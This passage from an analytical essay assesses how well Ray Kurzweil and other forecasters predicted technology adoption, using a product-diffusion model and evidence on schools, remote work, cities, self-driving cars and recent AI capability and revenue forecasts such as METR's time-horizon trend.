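In both fields, Kurzweil treated progress in an input as progress in the result. Faster hardware led to better chess, but programmers had measured how many rating points it added. Nobody had similarly measured how smaller chip features would help anyone assemble molecules, or how many cures cheaper genome sequencing would produce. He also sometimes counted the result too early. In 2010 he wrote that a gene therapy from a company on whose board he sat "has cured" a fatal lung disease, while also saying that it was still in human trials.

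Kurzweil argues in his defence that results follow once a field becomes digital, because researchers can then design treatments deliberately. Some evidence supports this. Eric Minikel and colleagues found in 2024 that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed in trials when human genetics supported the choice of target. The formula above omits this kind of benefit because it assumes a better input doesn't improve later stages. Fewer failures could eventually save far more money than cheap sequencing does directly.

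The Covid vaccines are Kurzweil's best example. Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. Testing and review still took until December, even with an extraordinary effort by governments and companies. Deloitte attributes the speed to flexible regulation, trial plans agreed in advance and unprecedented investment, and notes that the urgency faded after the emergency.

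Medicine could improve as fast as computing only if testing became digital too. Kurzweil expected this, and wrote that the scale and precision of biological simulators were doubling every year. If a simulator could predict a drug's effects on a patient over five years, companies could skip much of the wait. In 2025 the FDA announced plans to replace some animal tests with methods that include computer models, but it kept the requirement for trials in people.

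## Schools, work, cities and cars: forecasts that needed people to change

Many of Kurzweil's forecasts depended on the decisions of millions of people. Parents and school boards had to accept software before it could replace teachers. Cities could matter less only if employers let their staff work elsewhere and the staff wanted to move. Some of these forecasts, including those about reading on screens and buying music as files, came true roughly on time. Those about schools, remote work, cities and cars mostly didn't, and missing technology explains only part of the delay.

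### How a product spreads

In 1969 the American marketing researcher Frank Bass published an equation for the spread of a new product:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of the product's eventual users who have adopted it, and dF/dt is how fast that share grows each year. The remaining share is 1 − F, and each person in it has roughly a p + qF chance of adopting in a given year. Here p reflects adoption by people acting on their own, perhaps after seeing an advertisement, and q reflects imitation, which gets stronger as more people use the product.

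Suppose p is 0.01 and q is 0.4. At the start, a potential user has a 1 percent chance of adopting in a year. Once half of the eventual users have the product, the chance is 21 percent. Adoption therefore starts slowly, speeds up, and slows again as the supply of new users runs out. Solving the equation gives the time until half of the eventual users have adopted:

years to reach half = ln(2 + q/p) ÷ (p + q)

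With these values the answer is about 9 years. If imitation is half as strong, with a q of 0.2, it is about 15. In 1990, Fareena Sultan and colleagues averaged 213 published applications of such models and got a p of 0.03 and a q of 0.38, which gives six and a half years. So a forecaster who knows exactly when a product will go on sale can still be wrong by a decade about when it will be in common use.

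F is a share of eventual users, so it always approaches 100 percent, even for a product that few people want. The share of the whole population is F multiplied by the proportion who will ever want the product. The table shows how long it takes half the population to have the product when p is 0.01.

| People who will ever want it | Years to reach half the population, q = 0.4 | Years, q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
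| 100% | 9 | 15 |
| 80% | 10 | 17 |
| 60% | 13 | 22 |
| 51% | 19 | 33 |
| 49% | Never | Never |

If fewer than half the population will ever want something, a forecast that "most people" will use it will never come true. A lower price can add users who wanted the product but couldn't afford it, but it makes no difference to people who wouldn't take it even for free. Luu gives an example in *Futurist predictions*: the futurist Patrick Dixon was roughly right about how cheap phone lines would become but wrongly expected homes to have many of them.

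The ceiling is also the hardest number to estimate early. Before sales peak, very different ceilings can fit the same figures about equally well, just as an S-curve and an exponential can. The basic model also assumes that nobody stops using the product, which is clearly wrong for virtual reality headsets.

### Screens, music files and shopping

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would do most of their reading on displays, although a great deal of paper would remain. He marked this correct, citing email, text messages and online research. He also cited a survey in which American children aged 8 to 18 spent more than twice as long on computers as with print, not counting video games. Time on a computer isn't all reading, but the prediction was probably true by 2009 and is certainly true now.

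Kurzweil was wrong about books. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* quotes his forecast that by 2019 people would rarely use paper books or documents. In a 2021 Pew Research Center survey, 65 percent of American adults had read a printed book in the previous year, and 30 percent had read an e-book. In 2010 he pointed out that Amazon was selling more e-books than hardbacks, but e-book growth levelled off a few years later, seemingly at a lower level than he expected.

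The forecast about reading in general did better because hardly anyone had to decide to read on a screen. People started using email, the web and phones for other reasons, and all of these involved reading. Replacing a paper novel with an e-book is a separate choice, and many readers saw no reason to make it.

Kurzweil also predicted that most purchases of books, albums, videos, games and software would involve no physical object. He thought this was not quite true in 2009 but largely true in 2010. For American music, the research firm Nielsen found that digital purchases passed half of the total in 2011, so he was about two years early. He had also expected people to rent access to music and films, which turned out to matter more. In 2024 streaming brought in 84 percent of American recorded music revenue, and downloads about 2 percent.

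Music files had several advantages over most of the other changes he predicted. Each listener could switch alone, using a computer they already owned, and still keep their old CDs and listen to the same songs. Demand also came before the legal product. Napster, a free file-sharing service, attracted tens of millions of users between 1999 and 2001, when a court case shut it down. Only the record companies were reluctant, and they had a strong reason to give in.

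Shopping for physical goods changed more slowly. Kurzweil predicted that at least half of all transactions would take place online by 2009, and marked this correct mainly because banks trade trillions of dollars of currency electronically every day. The prediction was correct by value, but a reader in 1999 would probably have taken "transactions" to mean shopping. Online sales were about 4 percent of American retail sales in 2009 and about 16 percent in 2025. Selling coats online requires warehouses, vans and a system for returns, and some customers still want to try a coat on before buying it.

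Kurzweil also expected the vast majority of transactions in 2019 to include a simulated person. Luu criticises a similar forecast from 2005, about shopping in virtual reality, for assuming that companies would use new technology to give customers a better experience. They can also use it to provide the same experience at a lower cost, or a worse one at an even lower cost. A "buy" button costs less than a simulated shop assistant, and most customers seem content with it.

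### Computers in schools

In his 1990 book, Kurzweil described a portable computer for every child, with a screen as readable as a book, a wireless connection, good teaching software and the ability to understand speech. He expected a suitable machine around 2000 and widespread use by about 2010, because he assumed schools would lag by ten years.

The lag was a sensible addition, but too short. Maine began giving laptops to all its seventh-grade pupils in 2002, so machines that met much of Kurzweil's description existed on time. Yet by his own account in 2010, only a little over a quarter of American school districts had even a partial scheme to give every pupil a computer. In a 2021 survey by the trade publication Education Week, 90 percent of school and district leaders said they had a device for every middle and high school pupil, compared with about two-thirds before the pandemic. The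 actual lag was therefore about twenty years, and it took the pandemic to bring about the last large increase.

The 1990 book also listed teaching among the jobs that would still need a lot of human involvement in the first half of the twenty-first century. Kurzweil was much bolder in 1999, predicting that by 2009 schools would increasingly rely on software and teachers would mainly look after motivation, well-being and social skills. By 2019, he expected, most learning would take place through “intelligent, simulated software-based teachers”.

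The 1990 view has held up better. American public schools had about 16 pupils per teacher in 1999, when Kurzweil made the forecast, and about 15 in the early 2020s. Pupils use software in many lessons, but a teacher usually chooses it and tells them when to start.

Part of the problem was that the software didn't teach well enough. In 2007 Mark Dynarski and colleagues published a study for the US Department of Education of 16 reading and mathematics products in 132 schools. Classes that used the software did not get significantly better test scores than those that didn't. Julián Cristia and colleagues studied 319 rural schools in Peru and found that a large programme that gave children free laptops also had no measurable effect on mathematics or language scores.

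Other software was better. Kurt VanLehn's 2011 review found that programs which check each step of a pupil's working were nearly as effective as human tutors, mostly in subjects such as mathematics and physics. But pupils have to use them, and the education writer Laurence Holt pointed out in 2024 that studies of popular mathematics programs reported good results for pupils who used them as recommended, which only about 5 percent did. Getting the other 95 percent to do the work is a large part of a teacher's job. Kurzweil recognised this in his forecast for 2009, which left motivation to people, but he seems to have underestimated how much time it takes.

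The software has improved much since then. In 2019 *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* objected that nobody could download a history teacher and talk to it as they would to a person. Anyone with a phone can now do something close to that with a large language model. Alpha School, a small American chain of private schools, gives children about two hours of software-led lessons a day and employs adults as guides to motivate them, which closely resembles what Kurzweil predicted for 2009. It charges high fees and chooses its pupils, so its results are weak evidence of how well this would work in an ordinary school.

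### Why factories were slow to go electric

The economic historian Paul David offered a general explanation for such delays in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but electric motors supplied only about 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900 and did not supply half until about 1920.

In steam-powered factories, one large engine turned long shafts under the ceilings, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. The buildings had several storeys and heavy frames, and managers arranged the machines according to how much power each needed. When owners first bought electric motors, many used one to turn the same shafts, which saved some fuel but changed nothing else.

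The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then build lighter, single-storey factories, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this required a new factory, and architects and engineers who knew how to design one. An owner whose old factory still made money had good reason to wait. David estimated that the spread of these motors accounted for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s, four decades after Edison's power stations opened.

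A school that gives pupils laptops but keeps the same timetable, exams and class sizes is like a factory that uses an electric motor to turn its old shafts. The school would have to change all three to let children learn at their own speed with software. Schools also look after children while their parents work, so better lessons at home don't replace everything a school does.

Governments can speed this up a lot, as the US did with electronic medical records. Kurzweil predicted in 1990 that nationally coordinated databases would hold patients' lifetime records. In 2010 he cited a survey in which 38 percent of American office doctors used at least a partial electronic system, after what he called years of resistance. Under a 2009 law, the government paid doctors and hospitals more than $30 billion to adopt electronic records and later penalised those who didn't. By 2021 nearly nine in ten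 office doctors had them, though many systems still exchanged records badly. Computers had been good enough to handle medical records long before the law passed, and Kurzweil couldn't have predicted from trends in computing when Congress would act.

### Remote work and the pandemic

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 there would be a strong trend towards colleagues working in different places, and that people would routinely hold meetings at a distance. He marked both forecasts correct. For remote work, he cited a survey that found 33.7 million Americans teleworking at least one day a month, which is a low bar. The economists Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis estimate that Americans did about 0.4 percent of full paid workdays at home in 1965 and about 7 percent in 2019. The share doubled roughly every 13 years, which is a real trend but far slower than progress in computing.

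The technology for online meetings was already on sale by 2010. Kurzweil listed Skype, which had over 500 million registered users and offered free video calls, and several products for larger meetings. For the next ten years, most office workers could have held most of their meetings online but generally chose not to.

In March 2020 governments closed schools and offices in much of the world. Zoom, a video-calling service on sale since 2013, went from 10 million daily meeting participants in December 2019 to 300 million in April 2020. Little of the technology was new, so the pandemic is a fairly good natural experiment on what had held back remote work and teaching. The table gives approximate American figures. The last column shows the share of the rise from the starting level to the peak that remained at the later date.

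| Measure | Before | Peak | Later | Share of the rise that lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full paid workdays at home | 7% (2019) | 61% (May 2020) | 27% (2025) | 37% |
| College students taking any course online | 37% (2019) | 73% (2020) | 54% (2022) | 47% |
| College students studying only online | 18% (2019) | 45% (2020) | 26% (2022) | 30% |

By late 2021 nearly all American schools were teaching in person again, and only about 1 percent of public school pupils attended full-time virtual schools. Many parents had found remote classes exhausting. The classes also worked badly, and video calls couldn't make children pay attention. Dan Goldhaber, Thomas Kane and colleagues analysed test results from 2.1 million pupils and found that those in high-poverty schools that stayed remote for most of 2020–21 lost about half a year's normal progress in mathematics.

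The pandemic therefore doesn't show that only people's reluctance had held remote schooling back. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, the post that recruited volunteers for the second grading, argued that remote classes in 2020 shouldn't count as a success for Kurzweil because he had predicted them as the norm. That judgement was right for young children, but less clearly so for college students. Kurzweil had called distance learning commonplace in 2009, based on figures showing that nearly 20 percent of American students took an online course in 2006. Kling (2017), in *Reality vs. Kurzweil's expectations*, thought it had taken off a few years later and still wasn't comfortable for most teachers and students. More than half of students now take at least one course online, though most of them also attend classes in person.

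Remote work is the best evidence that people's unwillingness had been the obstacle. Its level in 2025 was almost four times that of 2019, an increase that would have taken about 25 years at the earlier rate of growth. Barrero, Bloom and Davis say it lasted because working at home went better than people had expected, it lost its stigma, and the average worker had spent about 15 hours and $561 on setting it up. David described complementary changes of this kind, and people made them in weeks because they had no choice.

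Managers also seem to have been too pessimistic about working from home. Bloom and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,612 employees of the Chinese travel company Trip.com, half of whom could work at home two days a week. Beforehand, managers expected the arrangement to reduce productivity by 2.6 percent on average. It had no measurable effect on performance and cut resignations by a third. By the end, the managers thought it slightly raised productivity.

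Even so, most work will probably not move home. Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that people could do 37 percent of American jobs entirely at home. Nurses, cooks and builders can't. (The 61 percent peak was higher partly because many people whose jobs can't be done at home weren't working in May 2020.) A forecast that most people will work entirely at home therefore can't come true until robots can do much of the physical work or the mix of jobs changes.

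Meetings returned to their old form the least. Microsoft reported in 2023 that users of its Teams software attended about three times as many online meetings and calls as in February 2020. One person at home can move a whole meeting to video, so a minority of remote workers can change the habits of everyone they work with. Before 2020, the same dependence discouraged remote work, because someone whose colleagues were all in one room gained little by staying at home.

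### The need for cities

In 1990, Kurzweil forecast that cities would become less necessary. He wrote that they were already spreading out, that communication technology would speed this up, and that people would eventually be able to live anywhere. If people can work together from anywhere, that forecast should be coming true.

The share of the world's population living in urban areas, by national definitions, rose from about 43 percent in 1990 to about 58 percent now. These figures alone aren't a fair test, because much of the growth came from people leaving farms in poorer countries, often for factory or service jobs. But rich cities grew too. New York City's population rose from 7.3 million in 1990 to 8.8 million in 2020, fell by several hundred thousand during the pandemic, and recovered to about 8.5 million by 2024.

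Kurzweil assumed that electronic communication would replace meeting in person. Jess Gaspar and Edward Glaeser argued in 1998 that it could also lead to more meetings, because people who can easily keep in touch have more relationships, some of which lead them to meet. A forecaster who knows only that calls will become nearly free therefore can't tell whether cities will shrink or grow. People also have reasons other than communication to live in cities. A couple who both need specialised jobs will find them more easily in a large city, and many people like having restaurants and friends nearby.

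Kurzweil was partly right about cities spreading out. Arjun Ramani and Nicholas Bloom found that people and businesses left the centres of large American cities during the pandemic, but most of the households that left moved to the suburbs of the same city. This makes sense, because someone who goes to the office two or three days a week can put up with a longer commute but can't live a thousand miles away. The change has hurt office buildings more than cities, and about a fifth of American office space was empty in 2025.

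A full test of the forecast may take decades, because families rarely move and a city's homes, railways and schools last much longer than a laptop. If remote work stays at its present level, more people may leave cities as they change jobs or retire. The forecast has no date, so it could still come true, but there is little evidence for it after more than 35 years of much cheaper communication.

### Intelligent roads and self-driving cars

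Kurzweil forecast that in 2009 drivers would use intelligent roads for long journeys. A car's computer would lock on to sensors in the road, and the driver could sit back and relax. He expected most roads to have automated driving systems by 2019. In 2010 he marked the 2009 forecast “Wrong (about ten years off)”. When Lev-Ram (2017), in *Why Futurist Ray Kurzweil Isn’t Worried About Technology Stealing Your Job*, asked him for a prediction that hadn't come true, he chose self-driving cars by 2009, but said it wasn't completely wrong because some experimental ones had existed.

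The original forecast was about roads, and it was more realistic than it now sounds. In 1991 Congress told the US Department of Transportation to develop an automated highway. In August 1997 a group of companies and universities demonstrated one near San Diego. Cars steered themselves along about 12 kilometres of motorway by following magnets in the road surface. The department withdrew its funding soon afterwards.

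Such a system needs governments and drivers to act together. Magnets in a road are useless until many cars can follow them, and few drivers will pay for a car that can do so until there are roads with magnets. Engineers avoided this problem by putting the sensors and computers in the car, so it could use ordinary roads. But the car then had to recognise pedestrians, roadworks and other drivers itself, which was a much harder software problem.

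In 2010 Kurzweil cited Google's test cars, which had driven 140,000 miles, and experts who expected consumers to have the technology in about ten years. People inside the industry were just as optimistic. According to an article discussed by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, Chris Urmson, a former leader of Google's project, had once hoped that driverless cars would be so plentiful by 2020 that his son wouldn't need a licence. Kai-Fu Lee, whose team had built the Sphinx speech recogniser, was more doubtful, and said that if a million Tesla robotaxis were working in 2020, he would eat them.

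Google's project became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. By September 2025 its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver. According to the company's own analysis, they had about 90 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The technology works, at least in the places Waymo has chosen. But Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so they cover 127 million miles in about twenty minutes.

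For most of the period since 1999, software was the main obstacle, but adoption matters more now. In a 2025 survey by the American Automobile Association, about six in ten drivers said they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car, and 13 percent said they would trust one. Some of that fear will probably fade as people try self-driving taxis. Regulators can also withdraw permission quickly. California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a rival owned mainly by General Motors, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in 2024.

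Replacing private cars will be slow even if everyone wants to. Americans own about 290 million cars and light trucks and buy about 16 million new ones a year. If every new vehicle could drive itself from tomorrow, and each replaced an ordinary one, half of the vehicles would be self-driving after:

145 million ÷ 16 million a year ≈ 9 years

Self-driving taxis can spread faster because each one serves many people. But Kurzweil's estimate of a ten-year delay was too optimistic, because neither intelligent roads nor self-driving cars were in general use by 2019.

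### Where Kurzweil allowed for adoption

Kurzweil made some allowance for people's habits. Besides the ten-year lag for schools, he correctly predicted that in 2009 human teachers in front of a class would still be prevalent, and that household robots would exist without being fully accepted. But he treated adoption mainly as a delay. He added ten years for schools and then expected nearly everyone to have the computer. That assumption is reasonable for a laptop but not for something many people will never want.

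He could also point out that cheaper hardware speeds up adoption. Schools could buy a computer for every child partly because the price of basic laptops fell to $200 or $300. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he calculated that the telephone took 35 years to reach a quarter of the American population, the mobile phone 13 and the web 7. In 2010, Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn found a similar pattern in data on 15 technologies across 166 countries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but they adopted newer ones sooner.

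These figures support Kurzweil's view that delays are getting shorter, but they are much weaker evidence about how widely a technology will eventually be used. In later work on 25 technologies, Comin and Martí Mestieri found that poorer countries had been catching up with richer ones in how soon they adopted a technology, while falling further behind in how much they used it. The same distinction applies within a country. If 30 percent of people want a product, it can pass Kurzweil's quarter mark quickly and still never reach most of the population.

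## Whether other forecasters show the same gap

If the gap in Kurzweil's record came from his own theory, forecasters who didn't rely on it should have made different mistakes. But two studies of earlier forecasts found much the same gap between computing and physical technologies. Neither study provides much evidence on whether forecasters overestimate how quickly people will adopt new technologies. Recent forecasts about AI are better evidence on that, and several of them erred in the opposite direction from Kurzweil's by expecting change too slowly.

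### A hundred innovations by the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, an American military strategist, and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that a panel judged about 80 percent of the forecasts in computers and communication to have come true on time, compared with fewer than about half in each of the other eight fields.

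In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) explains that eight experts independently rated each forecast from 1, for a remarkable success, to 5, for one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. About 45 percent of the forecasts averaged 2 or better, which counted as accurate. The futurist Andy Hines later graded the list himself and found that 49 percent had clearly happened and another 25 percent had come close. His results support the panel's overall figure, though not the split between fields.

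Albright attributed the split to the steady trends that forecasters could extend in computing and communication, which were already getting cheaper and more capable in 1967. Gordon Moore had published his observation about chips two years earlier. This is the same explanation as the one about long data series, applied to people who wrote decades before Kurzweil's main forecasts.

But the computing forecasts may also have been easier. One of the four best-rated was "pervasive business use of computers", which gives no number, and companies were already buying computers in 1967. Two of the four worst-rated were about human hibernation, which nobody had achieved. Muehlhauser notes that we have no baseline, such as a poll of experts from the time, for judging how obvious each forecast was.

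Kahn and Wiener's forecast about business computers also depended on adoption, and it was among the most successful on their list. Companies had 33 years to buy the machines and reorganise around them. Many of Kurzweil's forecasts allowed only ten years, so a delay that made one of his wrong could still have left Kahn and Wiener's correct.

### Military forecasts with adoption left out

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, graded 81 forecasts about land warfare in 2020. The forecasts came from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a think-tank report, a US Army project and a novel. Four to ten senior Army scientists, from a group of ten, scored each forecast from 0 to 1, and the average score was 0.76.

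The scientists had to count a forecast as true if anyone in the world had built and fully tested a working system, offered one for sale or put one into service, even experimentally, regardless of how many armies used the technology. Kott and Perconti chose this rule because armies often wait for a war before buying new equipment.

| Category | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | 0.95 |
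| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons for targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and other platforms | 0.66 |
| Weapons for targets in direct view | 0.50 |

The first three categories are mostly about handling information, and 36 of their 38 forecasts were at least half true. In the other four categories, 30 of 43 were. A difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 200 times. If we count only forecasts that were more than half true, the figures are 32 of 38 and 27 of 43, and a difference that large would arise by chance about once in 29 times.

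These odds probably overstate how firm the result is. Kott and Perconti described the pattern in the category averages before they tested it, and forecasts about related weapons tend to succeed or fail together. The forecasters also contradicted one another. One of the nine statements about direct-view weapons is that no ground or air platform would carry laser weapons, and another is that a combat aircraft's laser would be able to destroy other aircraft. These couldn't both be true, nor could a similar pair about electromagnetic guns, so some of that category's low score reflects disagreement between forecasters.

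Kott and Perconti also removed vague statements and changed "it is possible that" to "will", which could have lowered cautious forecasters' scores. They didn't count technologies that arrived without anyone predicting them. Their overall score also depends heavily on the grading rule. In a 2013 study they cite, by Fye and colleagues, only 14 percent of forecasts for more than ten years ahead succeeded, but the event had to happen close to the predicted year. In Kott and Perconti's military study, it only had to happen by 2020.

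Despite these weaknesses, the study is useful because slow adoption can't explain the difference it found. Physical technologies were harder to forecast even when one working example was enough for a forecast to count as correct. That fits Kurzweil's results with headsets and nanomachines, and makes it less likely that his theory alone caused the gap.

### A harsh review and a mild one

Two broader reviews of futurists reached very different conclusions. Luu graded people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, reading their forecasts as written. He gave Kurzweil 7 percent, the physicist Michio Kaku 3 percent and Patrick Dixon 10 percent. For comparison, he added people he remembered as good forecasters, which he admits introduces bias. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of his nine forecasts from 2004 right, and the economist Bryan Caplan reported winning all 23 of his bets,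 mostly by betting against rash claims.

Luu thinks the better forecasters succeeded because they knew their subjects in detail, while the futurists applied one or two big ideas to everything. He admires memos from the 1990s in which Microsoft executives foresaw that the web browser would become a platform more important than any operating system. This was a forecast about adoption as well as technology, but he couldn't score the memos because their predictions had no clear dates. Expertise doesn't always lead to good forecasts. Steve Ballmer of Microsoft later gave the iPhone "no chance" of a significant market share, and dictation was one of Kurzweil's worst misses even though he knew speech recognition as well as almost anyone.

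For *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022), Karnofsky asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade forecasts by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb searched about a third of their nonfiction for forecasts, most of which were for at least 30 years ahead. It scored each forecast for accuracy and difficulty, with the easiest covering things people already knew and the hardest covering things no trend pointed to. Asimov and Clarke were each right about half the time, though Clarke's successes were less impressive, and Heinlein was right about 35 percent of the time. Karnofsky called the group mediocre but far from clueless.

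Much of the disagreement is about grading. Luu objects that Karnofsky counts “weakly true” verdicts as successes when discussing the volunteer gradings of Kurzweil. Luu would count anything short of “true” as false. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a LessWrong reply, shows how much the results depend on the grading method. Only three of Kurzweil's statements about 2019 were “true” on average, but “true” was the most common verdict for fourteen. The reply also argues that a 50-year forecast that comes true a year late is much less seriously wrong than a five-year forecast that still hasn't come true.

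Luu and Karnofsky also want different things from a forecaster. Luu wants methods reliable enough to plan around, and a 10 percent success rate is useless for that. Karnofsky wants to know whether thinking about the distant future is hopeless, and getting half of a set of hard forecasts right is good evidence that it isn't. Neither compared computing with other subjects, so their totals don't show whether the gap is general. Karnofsky noticed, though, that Heinlein made many outlandish forecasts about space travel, which at least fits the pattern.

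### Forecasts about AI since 2021

Forecasts about AI are a better test of adoption because the same people have often predicted both what models would do and how much people would pay for or care about them. The earliest results included large underestimates of capability. In August 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how AI models would score on four standard tests. The forecasters expected the best model to solve 12.7 percent of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, by June 2022, but the best one solved 50.3 percent. They also underestimated progress on a test of general knowledge. Their other two forecasts were close, slightly too low for video recognition and slightly too high for image recognition.

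A larger tournament in 2022 brought together 169 experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-term questions). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to the AI progress that occurred on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the experts gave it 24.6 percent. For gold-level performance at the Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025, the figures were 2.3 and 8.6 percent.

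The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the experts had forecast $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, so they did better on AI and worse on climate. These differences seem to reflect the experts' general optimism more than better knowledge of either subject.

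Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Still, the result suggests that Kurzweil's basic method is a reasonable starting point where there is a series of past data to extend.

For 2025 there are forecasts of benchmarks, revenue and public opinion from a single survey. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, collected answers from 421 people between November 2024 and January 2025. The table gives the results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

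| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Real software problems solved | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybersecurity tasks solved | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks completed | 25% | 60% | 73% |
| Very hard mathematics problems solved | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
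| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were mostly close, though some people answered after OpenAI had announced a model that was much better at software and mathematics. The revenue forecast was about half the real figure, and the forecast of public concern was about three times too high. So the forecasters did worse on the questions about society, but they didn't consistently expect too much change.

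Percentage scores also make benchmark errors look small, because they can't exceed 100. On the cybersecurity test, forecasters expected models to fail 38 percent of the tasks, but the models failed 18 percent. The predicted failure rate was about twice the actual rate, which makes the error about as large as the one on revenue.

Old data caused part of the revenue error. The $4.7 billion starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the total at the end of that year was nearer $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of about 3.4 times. From the correct starting point, that growth would have given about $22 billion and removed roughly half of the error in proportional terms. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, which was nearly fivefold.

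Most people in this survey expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2040 or sooner, so they seemed more likely to overestimate its commercial success than to underestimate it. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third, overestimated nearly every benchmark but predicted only $17 billion of revenue. Revenue is an imperfect measure of how widely people use AI, however, because a few companies that spend heavily on programming tools can raise it as much as millions of ordinary subscribers can.

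Few forecasts of use itself have reached their target dates. One that has came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. That October he said this was true at Anthropic and some companies it worked with. Around the same time, Google put its own share at about half. Amodei's forecast was nearly right about what AI could do in a suitable workplace, but clearly too early for programmers in general.

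### METR's trend in task length

The best-known extrapolation in AI today comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It gives software tasks to people and to models, and uses the time people need as a measure of difficulty. For each model, it then fits a curve of this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^k)

The horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k measures how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of five hours and a k of 1, the model would complete a one-hour task 83 percent of the time and a 20-hour task 20 percent of the time. Task length is the time a person would need, and the model may finish much sooner.

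METR first estimated in 2025 that the time horizon of AI models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year* reported growth of about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

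As with Kurzweil's $4,000 computer, the forecast depends mainly on which growth rate the forecaster chooses. In November 2025 the leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. The horizon would reach about 17 hours by the end of 2026 if it doubled every seven months, and nearly 60 if it grew tenfold a year. In January 2026 Cotra predicted 24 hours.

By March she thought this was much too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026), she reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours, and she now expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year. But METR was running out of hard tasks. Only 19 were estimated to take a person more than eight hours, and the new model had solved 14 of them at least once. The 95 percent confidence interval for its horizon was 5.3 to 66 hours, which is compatible with either almost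 no progress since November or very fast progress.

METR has since added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks whose answers couldn't be checked automatically. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

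*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but if horizons double every four months, that would put the trend's timing off by only about five months.

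Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Some of the apparent acceleration in 2024, when the best models were in the easier range, may be due to this, but the growth since then can't be.

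A larger problem is that the tasks may not resemble ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 33 means a delay of about 20 months. The real delay would be longer, because OpenAI's internal horizon was also growing more slowly. Naam's comparison criticizes the extrapolations more than METR's own measurements, and the companies may define a task differently. But even a correct extrapolation of a test score can give the wrong date for when AI will do useful work.

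### The argument that AI will spread slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that forecasters can learn little from progress in AI models about how soon AI will change the economy. They separate inventing better methods from developing products, putting those products to first use, and making the slower changes that let organisations benefit from them. A laboratory can invent better methods faster without doing much to speed up the later stages.

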